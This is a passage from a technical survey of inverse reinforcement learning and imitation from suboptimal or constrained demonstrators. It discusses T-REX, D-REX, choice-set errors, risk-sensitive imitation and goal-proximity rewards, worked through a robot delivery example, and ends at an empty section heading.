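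This is good evidence that small modelling errors needn't be disastrous, but the test conditions were favourable. Each task had only one unknown number, and the model improved by blending in the correct answer, which a researcher wouldn't have.

The Boltzmann model's error is also large for the over-cautious person. Given the true returns of 10 and 6 and $\beta=1$, the model predicts the short corridor on 98% of trips, but the person takes it on 20%, a KL divergence of about 2.7. The result from Hong and colleagues therefore gives no reason to expect the inferred reward to be close to the true one.

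### Limiting the loss without modelling its cause

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a model of human error altogether. For each demonstrator $k$, someone states an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far their return falls short of the best. The learner keeps every reward function that satisfies all of these limits:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k.$$

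Suppose the engineer knows that the over-cautious person loses at most 3.2 per trip. If the short corridor is better by $x$, the person loses $0.8x$, so $x$ is at most 4. If the long corridor is better by $y$, the person loses $0.2y$, so $y$ can be up to 16. The possible rewards include the true one, but the robot can't determine from them which corridor to take.

If we add a colleague who takes the short corridor 90% of the time and loses at most 0.4, the long corridor can be better by at most 0.44, while the short one can still be better by up to 4. A robot that always takes the short corridor then risks losing at most 0.44 for a possible gain of up to 4.

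The second person in this example is close to optimal, but Kim and colleagues prove that this isn't always necessary. Several bad demonstrators can be enough if their limits together exclude the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their method recovers the right set of rewards, while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error.

The limits depend on the engineer's estimate of how much each person loses. If the engineer assumes that the over-cautious person loses at most 1 when the true loss is larger, the learner excludes the true reward. If the limits are too generous, it excludes very little. It can never exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, since nobody can fall short under it, so Kim and colleagues need extra rules for choosing a useful reward from those that remain. Still, it may be easier to estimate how much a person loses than to explain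 why.

### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows the right model of human error, a learner could try to find it in the data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner in simulated grid worlds where seven squares gave positive or negative rewards. One version first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another had no known rewards, so it started from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and adjusted the planner and rewards together.

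The 12 simulated demonstrators included some that overvalued the present, planned only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose actions with Boltzmann noise. The scores measure how much of the best possible reward an agent collected when it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start | Learned, no such start |
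|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 2.6 |
| Over-cautious | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Overvalues the present, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 2.6 |

The last column illustrates the impossibility argument. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the learner recovered almost nothing useful, yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions best. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new grid worlds, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. An engineer who chose a method by its predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that recovered the least.

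Learning the bias helped on average, but the neural planner was inaccurate. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with about 87% for learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

Even a method that assumed the over-cautious demonstrator was optimal learned from it surprisingly easily, because the demonstrator took a roundabout route but still ended up at the best square, and the learner needed only the destination. The same method would not do as well in the delivery example, where the learner has to find out the value of the route itself.

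*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network to predict rewards directly from recordings of behaviour. The network is trained on many tasks, each with recordings of someone's behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. Given recordings of a new task, it predicts the reward of any state, and a robot then learns to maximise the predicted reward.

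The experiments used a simulated robot arm with 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. One trained on the true reward scored 0.903. Three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less because there was nothing useful to copy.

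In a harder test, the demonstrator circled around the wrong place. The network still learned to infer the right place, because the demonstrator's error followed a pattern. On a reaching task, it scored 0.93, against 0.96 for the true reward. It needed a lot of data for harder tasks. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, its score for picking up and placing an object fell to 0.02. On the grid-world test from Shah and colleagues, for every type of demonstrator, the new method did at least as well as their planner with known rewards.

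The method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone can't. If the training tasks show that people take a short corridor on only 20% of trips when it is worth 4 more, the network can infer the same difference when people show this habit in a new building. But it must assume that people err there as they did in training. If they avoid the new corridor because patients are sleeping there, the network will still treat this as excessive caution. The results also don't show how consistent real people's errors are from task to task, because Schwarzer and colleagues used simulated demonstrators with programmed errors.

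### Options the demonstrator did not have

Suppose the short corridor is locked on four days out of five. A person who takes it whenever it is open will use it on 20% of trips, even if they have no fear of it and no fondness for the long corridor. If the recording doesn't show the lock, the learner will treat each detour as a choice.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one with more peanuts. If the robot assumes they saw both, it infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

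They sorted such errors into five classes, according to how the real and assumed options overlap and whether the person had access to the best one. They tested each class 24 times in grid worlds containing lava. The median loss was zero in every class, because the robot often chose the same path it would have chosen without the error, but the average loss varied widely. When the robot wrongly assumed the person had the best option, but included all of the person's real options, the average loss was 0.228. When it also overlooked some of the real options, the average was 2.059, and the worst case was nearly 25.

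The loss was so large because the person's choice could be the worst option the robot considered. For example, a person with only two bad paths picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other path the robot considers is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers longer paths and more lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this reversal less likely. But the locked corridor would still mislead a robot that follows this advice, because the extra option it assumes is the one the person lacked.

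Missing information, like missing options, can make a good decision look like a mistake. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) consider records, such as those from healthcare, that omit something the decision-maker could see. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions appear optimal. If a small and plausible change is enough, such as adding a "closed" sign that was outside the camera's view, an engineer has reason to check the recording before blaming the person.

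### What missing actions add

Most of these methods use the demonstrator's actions, and a recording without them shows only what happened, not what the person tried to do. Suppose staff sometimes stop people at the entrance to the short corridor and send them the long way round. Let $d$ be the probability of this, and let the person know it. The recordings still show the short corridor on 20% of trips, so the person must have tried to use it on a share $q=0.2/(1-d)$ of them. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$, the inferred values are:

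| Chance of being sent round ($d$) | Share of trips on which the person tried the short corridor | Inferred value of the short corridor, relative to the long one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.81 |
| 75% | 80% | +5.55 |

The learner would see the attempts directly if actions were recorded, but here it has to rely on its own estimate of $d$, and the preferred corridor changes when $d$ passes 60%. Skalse and Abate's result about the effects of actions is therefore more serious for imitation from observation, because the learner needs an accurate model of those effects to work out both what the person tried to do and why.

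When the demonstrator's body differs from the robot's, the learner also may not know what else the demonstrator could have done. A video of a person walking around a step doesn't show whether the person could have climbed it. Effort is also hard to see. A person may take a longer path because it is less tiring.

Supervised reward inference avoids some of these problems because its network learns from sequences of observations and doesn't have to reconstruct the actions. Schwarzer and colleagues note that the planner-based method from Shah and colleagues can't use recordings without actions. However, supervised reward inference moves the difficulty to the training data, which has to contain the same kinds of interference, limits and effort as the new task.

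### When caution is a preference

A person may reasonably prefer a lower average return, though the delivery example has so far treated a higher one as better. Suppose the short corridor returns 11 on 98% of trips and −39 on the other 2%, when there is a collision, for an average of 10. The long corridor always returns 6. A person who prefers a certain 6 to a small chance of losing 39 may fully understand the odds and simply dislike the risk. A robot that treats this preference as a bias and corrects for it will have a higher average return, but it will occasionally have an accident that the person was trying to avoid.

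Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, treat the demonstrator's attitude to risk as something to preserve. They point out that visitation matching keeps the average return but can lose the rest of the distribution. For example, suppose a courier makes two trips a day and earns 1 for a fast trip and 0 for a slow one. The morning trip is fast half the time, by luck, and the courier hurries in the afternoon only if the morning trip was slow, so the total is always 1. If the state doesn't record the morning's result, an imitator can match visitation by hurrying on a random half of afternoons, which keeps the average at 1 but makes the total 0 on some days and 2 on others.

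An imitator whose state doesn't include the morning's result can match the courier's visitation exactly by hurrying on half of all afternoons. It also averages 1 a day, but it earns nothing on a quarter of days and 2 on another quarter. The Wasserstein distance between its distribution of daily totals and the courier's is 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy depend on the reward collected so far, and match the whole distribution of returns. Their simpler algorithm, RS-BC, clones the demonstrator's actions separately for each combination of state and rounded reward total. They tested it on 50 small random problems in which the demonstrator's choices depended on the past. With 10,000 recordings, its average Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's returns was 0.005, against 0.068 for ordinary behavioural cloning. With 20 recordings, the distances were 0.081 for RS-BC and 0.099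 for ordinary cloning. When the demonstrator's choices depended only on the current state and time step, ordinary cloning was slightly better.

Both their algorithms need the demonstrator's actions and a known reward function, and they leave learning from states alone to future work. When the reward is unknown, they prove that a manageable number of recordings is enough in principle if the learner knows what each action does, but they have no practical algorithm for this case.

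Matching the distribution of returns also can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a mistaken belief about it. A person who thinks collisions are five times as common as they really are will produce the same returns as someone who knows the odds and is very careful, and the robot will copy either one.

An engineer could tell a bias from a goal by showing the demonstrator the short corridor's accident record. If they then switch to the short corridor, they had probably overestimated the danger. If they keep taking the long one, their caution is more likely a preference, and a robot working for them should respect it. The test works only if they believe the record, and it requires access to them, which an archive of old videos doesn't provide.

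## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Ranking, unlike the accident-record test, works on old videos, because anyone who can judge which of two recordings went better can rank them, even years later. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) based the T-REX algorithm on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX needs recordings of states or images but not actions, and the recordings can all be poor as long as they are roughly ordered from worst to best.

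### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX trains a neural network to give each state $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$. The predicted return of a recording $\tau$ is the sum over its states, $\hat J(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r(s)$. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}.$$

The fraction applies the Boltzmann model from the previous section to the person who ranks instead of the person who acts. If the network predicts a return of 2 for the better recording and 1 for the worse one, the fraction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it predicts the reverse, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the reward of states that are more common in the better recording and lowers the reward of those more common in the worse one.

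Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of short clips cut at random from the recordings. Each clip takes the rank of its recording, but that rank is sometimes wrong for the clip because a good run can start slowly. For most Atari games, the clip from the better recording therefore has to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This rule also favours rewards that rise as the game goes on.

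Finally, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises $\hat r$. The imitator can outperform every recording if the network has learned a trend that continues beyond them. Suppose three recordings show a robot walking 1, 2 and 3 metres, ranked in that order. If the network learns to reward distance, walking further than 3 metres earns the robot a higher reward. But the network might instead learn to reward something that happened to increase along with distance, such as time spent upright.

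### What T-REX achieved in 2019

The main demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning agents at different stages of training. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by true score, then repeated the Atari test with rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of videos. The scores below are averages for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly |
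|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The Q*bert score is less impressive than it looks because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge, that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the network learned to reward long games, which did not lead to significant wins.

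T-REX also improved on poor demonstrations for a simulated HalfCheetah. The best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, T-REX covered 46.9, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. T-REX's policy crawled like the demonstrators, but faster. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX did worse than the best demonstration, covering 7.3 compared with 54.6, even with a better set of demonstrations.

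A smaller test used recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games, including Q*bert (6,869 against 875). It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In that game, as in Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rankings by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking for the Hopper robot. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. With the online workers' rankings, it still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight Atari games, although the workers got 12% to 41% of pairs wrong. It also worked about as well on most of the walking tasks when the researchers ranked the recordings by age, assuming that an agent improves during training.

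### When an imitator is sure to beat its demonstrator

The experiments show that T-REX can beat a demonstrator but don't explain when to expect it. In their later paper on D-REX, which creates rankings automatically, Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Let the learned reward be a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $\|\epsilon\|$ be its largest error in any state. The imitator is certain to beat the demonstrator if

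$$J^*-J(\pi^E)\ >\ \epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's gap from the optimum. The *feature-count error* $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the imitator and an optimal policy in the discounted total of any one feature.

The right side bounds the imitator's shortfall. An error of $\|\epsilon\|$ at every step can make one policy look better by $\|\epsilon\|/(1-\gamma)$ and another look worse by the same amount, which explains the factor of 2. The condition therefore requires the imitator's largest possible shortfall to be smaller than the demonstrator's actual shortfall.

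With $\gamma=0.9$, $\|\epsilon\|=0.05$ and a feature-count error of 0.5, the right side is $1+0.5=1.5$. The over-cautious person in the delivery example falls short by 3.2, so an imitator with these errors would earn at least 8.5 and beat the person's 6.8. If a demonstrator falls short by only 1, the imitator may still win, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

An engineer can't check this condition, because that would require knowing the true reward. The largest error is also taken over every state, including those that no recording shows. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, provided the learned reward is accurate.

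### How comparisons narrow down the reward

Rankings can make the learned reward more accurate because they provide information that even a perfect demonstration lacks. Suppose a robot can put a strawberry in a bowl, on the table or on the floor. A demonstration of the best behaviour shows that the bowl is at least as good as the alternatives. A reward of 1 for the bowl and 0 for the other two places fits this demonstration. But if someone later moves the bowl out of reach, that reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the table to the floor. Ranking the table above the floor rules out this reward, as well as any reward that is the same for all three places.

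For a reward of the form $w^\top\phi(s)$, each comparison excludes all the weights on one side of a plane:

$$w^\top\big(\Phi_{\tau_j}-\Phi_{\tau_i}\big)>0,$$

where $\Phi_\tau$ lists the discounted feature totals of a recording. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more possible rewards than knowing the optimal policy alone. Under simplifying assumptions, each randomly chosen comparison also removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99%. They acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice. Real ones overlap, and ten pairs that differ only in speed reveal nothing about noise.

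T-REX can learn the wrong reward even from correct comparisons if important ones are missing. In an example from Kim and colleagues, only the first of three actions earns a reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others nearly always take the second, say 95% of the time, and otherwise take the first. A fourth always takes the third action. The ranking correctly places each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth but doesn't compare those three with one another.

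If rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, T-REX assigns the whole reward to the second action, because it dominates two of the three winning recordings. A robot that maximises this learned reward earns none of the true reward. One comparison between the best demonstrator and either of the two middling ones would move most of the learned reward to the first action. People collecting rankings should therefore compare good recordings with mediocre ones, as well as separating both from obvious failures.

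### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX removes the need for a person to rank anything:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice otherwise.
3. Rank each run above every run with more noise.
4. Give this ranking to T-REX and train a policy on the resulting reward.

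The Atari experiments used five noise levels from 2% to 100%, with 20 runs at each level. The best policies from three training runs outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The return on HalfCheetah rose from 188 to 973, and the Beam Rider score rose from 2,216 to 7,220, but the Pong score fell from 14 to −9.5. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents, whose performance reliably got worse when noise was added.

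Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions for the cloning step. Brown and colleagues suggest that a method for imitation from observation could produce the clone instead. BCO could do this by inferring the actions, but errors in its inverse dynamics model would then affect every run that D-REX ranks. D-REX also has to execute the noisy runs, including completely random ones, which could be unsafe on a real robot.

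### When the ranking is upside down

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator performs better than random behaviour and that adding noise to a clone of the demonstrator makes it perform worse. The over-cautious person violates both assumptions. The 2019 experiments didn't include such a demonstrator, so the following predictions come from the method's stated assumptions.

A clone that matches the person takes the short corridor on 20% of trips, and a random choice takes it on 50%. With noise, the expected return is $6.8+1.2\epsilon$:

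| Noise level | Trips through the short corridor | Return | Place in D-REX's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 6.8 | Best |
| 50% | 35% | 7.4 | Middle |
| 100% | 50% | 8.0 | Worst |

The ranking favours the wrong corridor. When D-REX compares a run without noise to a completely random one, it ranks a long-corridor trip above a short-corridor trip in 40% of pairs and does the opposite in 10%. In the rest, both runs take the same route. T-REX therefore learns a higher reward for the long corridor, and a robot that maximises this reward always takes it. The robot earns 6, which is less than the person earns and less than it would earn by choosing a corridor at random.

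The proof that noise does harm shows where the argument fails. If the clone takes the best of $|A|$ actions with probability $\beta$, the chance of a mistake at noise level $\epsilon$ is

$$(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

This rises with $\epsilon$ only if $\beta$ is greater than $1/|A|$, meaning the clone picks the best action more often than chance would. Brown and colleagues assume there are many actions, which makes $1/|A|$ negligible. With two corridors, $1/|A|$ is 0.5 and the person's $\beta$ is 0.2, so the condition fails.

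A demonstrator can be far better than random overall and still worse than random at one choice. On a real delivery, random motor commands would drive the robot into walls, so its total return would fall as noise increased. Brown and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting return against noise, and by that check it would appear to hold here. But the less noisy runs would also contain more trips through the long corridor, so the learned reward would probably favour both arriving and taking the detour. The learned reward can favour any habit that is more common in the clone than in random behaviour.

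A human ranker can make the same mistake. If the over-cautious person ranks every long-corridor trip above every short one, T-REX learns the same wrong reward, and the robot again earns 6. Adding more rankers doesn't help if they are over-cautious too.

T-REX's tolerance for ranking errors of up to 15% was measured with random swaps, so it offers little protection against systematic errors. If only 5% of the pairs compare the two corridors and the ranker gets all of them wrong, the overall error rate can still be well below 15%, but all the direct evidence about the corridors favors the wrong one.

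The result also violates the condition for beating the demonstrator. The true returns differ by 4, so a reward that ranks the corridors in the wrong order must have an error large enough that $2\|\epsilon\|/(1-\gamma)$ is at least 4, which is more than the person's gap of 3.2.

A ranker who doesn't share the bias can correct it. Suppose a colleague who knows the accident record ranks ten of the person's trips and places the two through the short corridor above the other eight. This gives 16 comparisons in favour of the short route, from which T-REX can learn to take it every time and earn 10. A majority vote would discard those two trips because they are rare, but T-REX needs only enough of them to compare the routes fairly.

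### Later work on rankings

*SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) describes D-REX's noise assumptions as imperfect and checks the resulting rankings against outside information. It drops a pair of runs if the higher-ranked one has a lower score or a worse outcome. In the delivery example, a score based on delivery time would remove every pair that ranks the long corridor above the short one, if the short one is quicker, but a score that records only whether the parcel arrived would remove none of them.

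Crowley and colleagues tested their learned reward in a simulated game of capture the flag between boats. It rose when one side captured a flag and fell when the other did, while D-REX's reward showed no clear pattern, partly because its rule about when clips start treats later moments as better even in a losing game. They did not train a policy on the new reward. The real boats that played on the Charles River ran a cloned policy, with one win, one loss and one draw, so the study did not test whether the new reward improves behaviour.

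*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2025) uses T-REX's reward to label a fixed dataset, then trains a policy on it without further trial and error. On 12 D4RL datasets, TROFI averaged 80.3 when the ranking covered 5% of the trajectories and 80.0 when it covered all of them. Training on the true reward averaged 82.7, and training on a constant reward averaged about 36. The paper's main comparison gives TROFI a higher average, about 85, because it uses the best of four ranking sizes for each dataset. The rankings came from true returns, so these results show that a small, correct ranking can be enough, but they don't show how well human rankings would work.

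Newer reward models for robots also learn from pairs of videos that nobody ranked by hand. *Robometer* (2026) trains on both progress labels and comparisons between videos. It creates some of the pairs by rewinding a video or using one from a different task. Adding comparisons made it better at distinguishing successful from suboptimal behaviour, even when it trained only on expert demonstrations. However, a model can't learn whether a detour was necessary by comparing it with the same detour rewound.

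### Knowing what is good without a ranking

An engineer without a trustworthy ranker may still know which features of behaviour are good or bad. For example, most people agree that collisions are bad and that speed is good, all else being equal, even if they disagree about how to trade one for the other. Syed and Schapire showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that this knowledge can be enough to outperform a demonstrator.

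They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, each defined so that more is better. The weights $w$ are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

$$v^*=\max_\pi\ \min_w\ w^\top\big(\Phi_\pi-\Phi_{\pi^E}\big).$$

Copying the demonstrator gives an advantage of 0, so $v^*$ is never negative. With enough data and training, the learned policy's return is at least the demonstrator's return plus $v^*$, minus a small error. The demonstrations need to record only the states the demonstrator visited, but the learner also needs a model of how actions affect the world.

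In a driving simulator, one demonstrator deliberately drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. An earlier method that matches feature totals reproduced these figures exactly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It achieved the same results without a demonstrator, so its good driving here came from the features rather than the demonstration. A second demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The algorithm matched that speed with 0.5 collisions per second.

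The engineer has to get the direction of each feature right. If the direction is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. When every feature is paired with its negative, $v^*$ is 0 and the algorithm goes back to copying the demonstrator.

In the delivery example, if the features are speed and saved energy and the short corridor is better on both, the algorithm takes it every time, however rarely the person did. If safety is a third feature and the long corridor is slightly safer, using the short corridor more often would reduce safety and using it less often would reduce speed, so the algorithm uses it 20% of the time, as the person did. The algorithm is guaranteed to improve on the person only if no weighting of the features could make the person's behaviour optimal.

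## Using progress and feedback to improve on a limited demonstrator

Ranking recordings helps only if some are better than others in the respect that matters. A joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time slows every recording in the same way, however skilled the operator. The constrained demonstrators that Li and colleagues study may therefore all be unable to show the robot's best behaviour.

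Two methods from late 2025 use such recordings for direction without requiring the robot to follow the same path. LfCD-GRIP, from Li and colleagues, rewards the robot for getting closer to the state where the recordings end. DIIQN, from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, trains the robot on the task's real reward and uses the recordings as guidance.

### Could the person have done better?

A robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a demonstration if it ignores the interface the demonstrator used. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and tries to keep a cup of coffee upright, but spills at least 75% of it every time. Whether the spilling looks deliberate depends on the person's *choice set*, the movements they were able to make.

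Suppose the robot initially thinks the person is equally likely to be trying to keep the coffee or to spill it. It uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta=5$, where the reward is the share of coffee kept under the first aim and the share spilled under the second. It then sees one recording in which the person spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, it infers a 92% probability that the person was trying to spill it. If it assumes that only 75% and 100% were possible, it infers a 78% probability that the person was trying to keep it.

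Jonnavittula and Losey prove that if the person always makes their best available choice, a robot that overestimates the person's options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing in the worst case. They therefore recommend underestimating, whereas Freedman and colleagues suggested assuming too many options. Their results conflict less than their recommendations do. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, the largest losses occurred when the robot both omitted real options and added a better one that the person lacked. Jonnavittula and Losey try to exclude that better, unavailable option.

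The algorithm compares each recording only with similar or simpler ones. It makes these by adding small random changes, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. Ten students tested it on three tasks, steering a seven-joint robot arm with a two-axis joystick. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from a method that assumed the students could do anything, and than those from a method that used only the random changes.

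The algorithm needs the joystick commands, which a video doesn't contain. It also treats each recording as close to the best the person could do, so someone who deliberately pours three quarters of a cup into a jug would look like someone struggling to hold the cup upright.

Engineers can also improve the interface. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, the operator can trigger ready-made routines for motions that are awkward to steer, such as unscrewing a lid, and the policy learns when to trigger them. On three real tasks, each policy with a routine did at least as well as its counterpart without one. But someone has to know which motions are hard to demonstrate through the interface and program a routine for each.

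### Progress as a reward

LfCD-GRIP builds on a reward that Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*. They assume that every recording ends in success, so the number of steps left shows how close a state is to the goal. For the state at step $t$ of a recording with $T$ steps, a network $f$ learns to output the *goal proximity*

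$$f(s_t)=\delta^{\,T-t},$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.9$, the last state gets 1, the one before it 0.9, and the state ten steps from the end 0.35. The reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is the increase, $f(s')-f(s)$, so the method needs no actions.

The rewards along a path add up to the difference between the values at its two ends. The total reward for a path from 0.35 to 1 is 0.65, whether it takes four steps or ten. The quicker path is better only because of discounting, which makes later rewards worth less.

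With this reward, the delivery robot can avoid copying the person's habit. Suppose again that the short corridor takes 10 steps and the long one 20, and the person takes the long one on 80% of trips. The label at the fork averages about 0.17. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted rewards from there add up to about 0.80 through the short corridor and 0.73 through the long one. A robot that maximises this sum always takes the short corridor and earns 10. The person's few trips through the short corridor are enough, because the labels depend on the time left and not on how often the person chose each route.

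If the network were trained only on labels from the recordings, it could output high values in unfamiliar states, and the robot would seek those states out. Lee and colleagues therefore also train the network to output 0 for every state the robot visits. Where the robot visits the same states as the demonstrator, the output settles at about half the demonstrator's label. They also add a small penalty for states where several copies of the network give different outputs.

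The reward worked well when the robot started from positions that the recordings didn't cover. With it, a robot arm succeeded at picking up a block 75% of the time. With a discriminator that compared single states, the success rate was 1%, or 15% when a standard technique was added to help the discriminator generalise.

### Making a shortcut visible

The zero labels become a problem when the best route lies outside the recordings. Suppose a two-step shortcut leads from a state ten steps from the goal to a state two steps from it, and no recording contains its midpoint. The network learns to output 0 there, so the robot receives a reward of -0.35 for the first step of the shortcut and 0.81 for the second. The robot would gain overall by taking both steps, but while it is still exploring, the first looks like a mistake. On a longer shortcut, it would have to explore many states without any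 sign of progress before reaching one that appears in the recordings.

LfCD-GRIP fills in the missing labels:

1. Run the current policy and store the path.
2. Calculate $f$ several times for each state on the path, switching off a random part of the network each time (a technique called dropout). Trust the state if the outputs vary less than they do for the demonstrator's most uncertain state.
3. Where two trusted states lie on the same path, give the states between them intermediate labels.
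4. Retrain $f$ with these labels, improve the policy and repeat.

The interpolation works on the exponent, which is the estimated number of steps left. If the trusted states have exponents $n_0$ and $n_1$ and lie $m$ steps apart, the state $k$ steps after the first one gets the label

$$\hat f_k=\delta^{\,n_0+\frac{k}{m}(n_1-n_0)}.$$

In the example, the exponents at the two ends are 10 and 2, so the midpoint gets 6 and its label is $0.9^6\approx0.53$. The two steps of the shortcut earn 0.18 and 0.28. They still add up to 0.46, but the robot now gets a positive reward for the first step.

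Early in training, the trusted states may be mislabeled. LfCD-GRIP therefore starts by replacing all the interpolated labels with 0 and does so less often as training continues. Without this precaution, the policy failed to learn a picking task.

A maze experiment supports the idea that exploration is the main obstacle, since a stronger incentive to be quick evidently didn't help the robot find a quicker route. Li and colleagues added a penalty for every step to the older proximity reward, testing three penalty sizes. The robot took 111, 112 and 119 steps on average with the penalties, compared with 112 without one and 101 with LfCD-GRIP.

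The trust test measures only whether the network's outputs agree with one another, so wrong outputs can pass it. It can also be sensitive to settings. In a grid world where LfCD-GRIP normally took 25.2 steps, it took 29.5 when it calculated $f$ three times per state instead of five. With ten rounds of pretraining on the recordings instead of two, it took 33.5, longer than the demonstrator's own path.

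### How much faster than the demonstrator

In that grid world, the demonstrator could move in four directions and the robot could also move diagonally. The only recording followed the top and right edges for 32 steps. LfCD-GRIP came close to the shortest possible path of 24 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32.

The gain from interpolation was much smaller in the maze, where a ball had to roll to a target. The demonstrator could accelerate only a tenth as hard as the robot and needed 264 steps on average. The robot needed about 103 with LfCD-GRIP and 113 with the reward from Lee and colleagues. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding progress and letting the robot use its full strength. Strength alone wasn't enough. Every GAIfO action exceeded the demonstrator's limit, but GAIfO reached the target in only 51% of attempts, compared with 100% for LfCD-GRIP.

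Li and colleagues also varied how far the demonstrator could move per step in a task where an arm pushes a block. When the demonstrator could use 70% of the robot's range of motion per step, LfCD-GRIP and the older proximity reward both did well. At 5%, the older reward did much worse, but LfCD-GRIP still found short paths.

The demonstrators in these tests were planning programs and scripts with artificial limits. For the test on a real arm, people recorded 550 demonstrations in simulation with a game controller that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. The robot also learned in simulation, and the real arm then picked up a cube in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a policy trained by behavioural cloning. That is about eight times as fast, though the paper rounds it up to ten. None of the other methods learned the task even in simulation.

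This is good evidence that a robot can overcome a slow interface, but the task was easy. The cube started in one of three positions, the gripper always pointed down, and the robot received measured positions instead of images.

### Mistakes that look like progress

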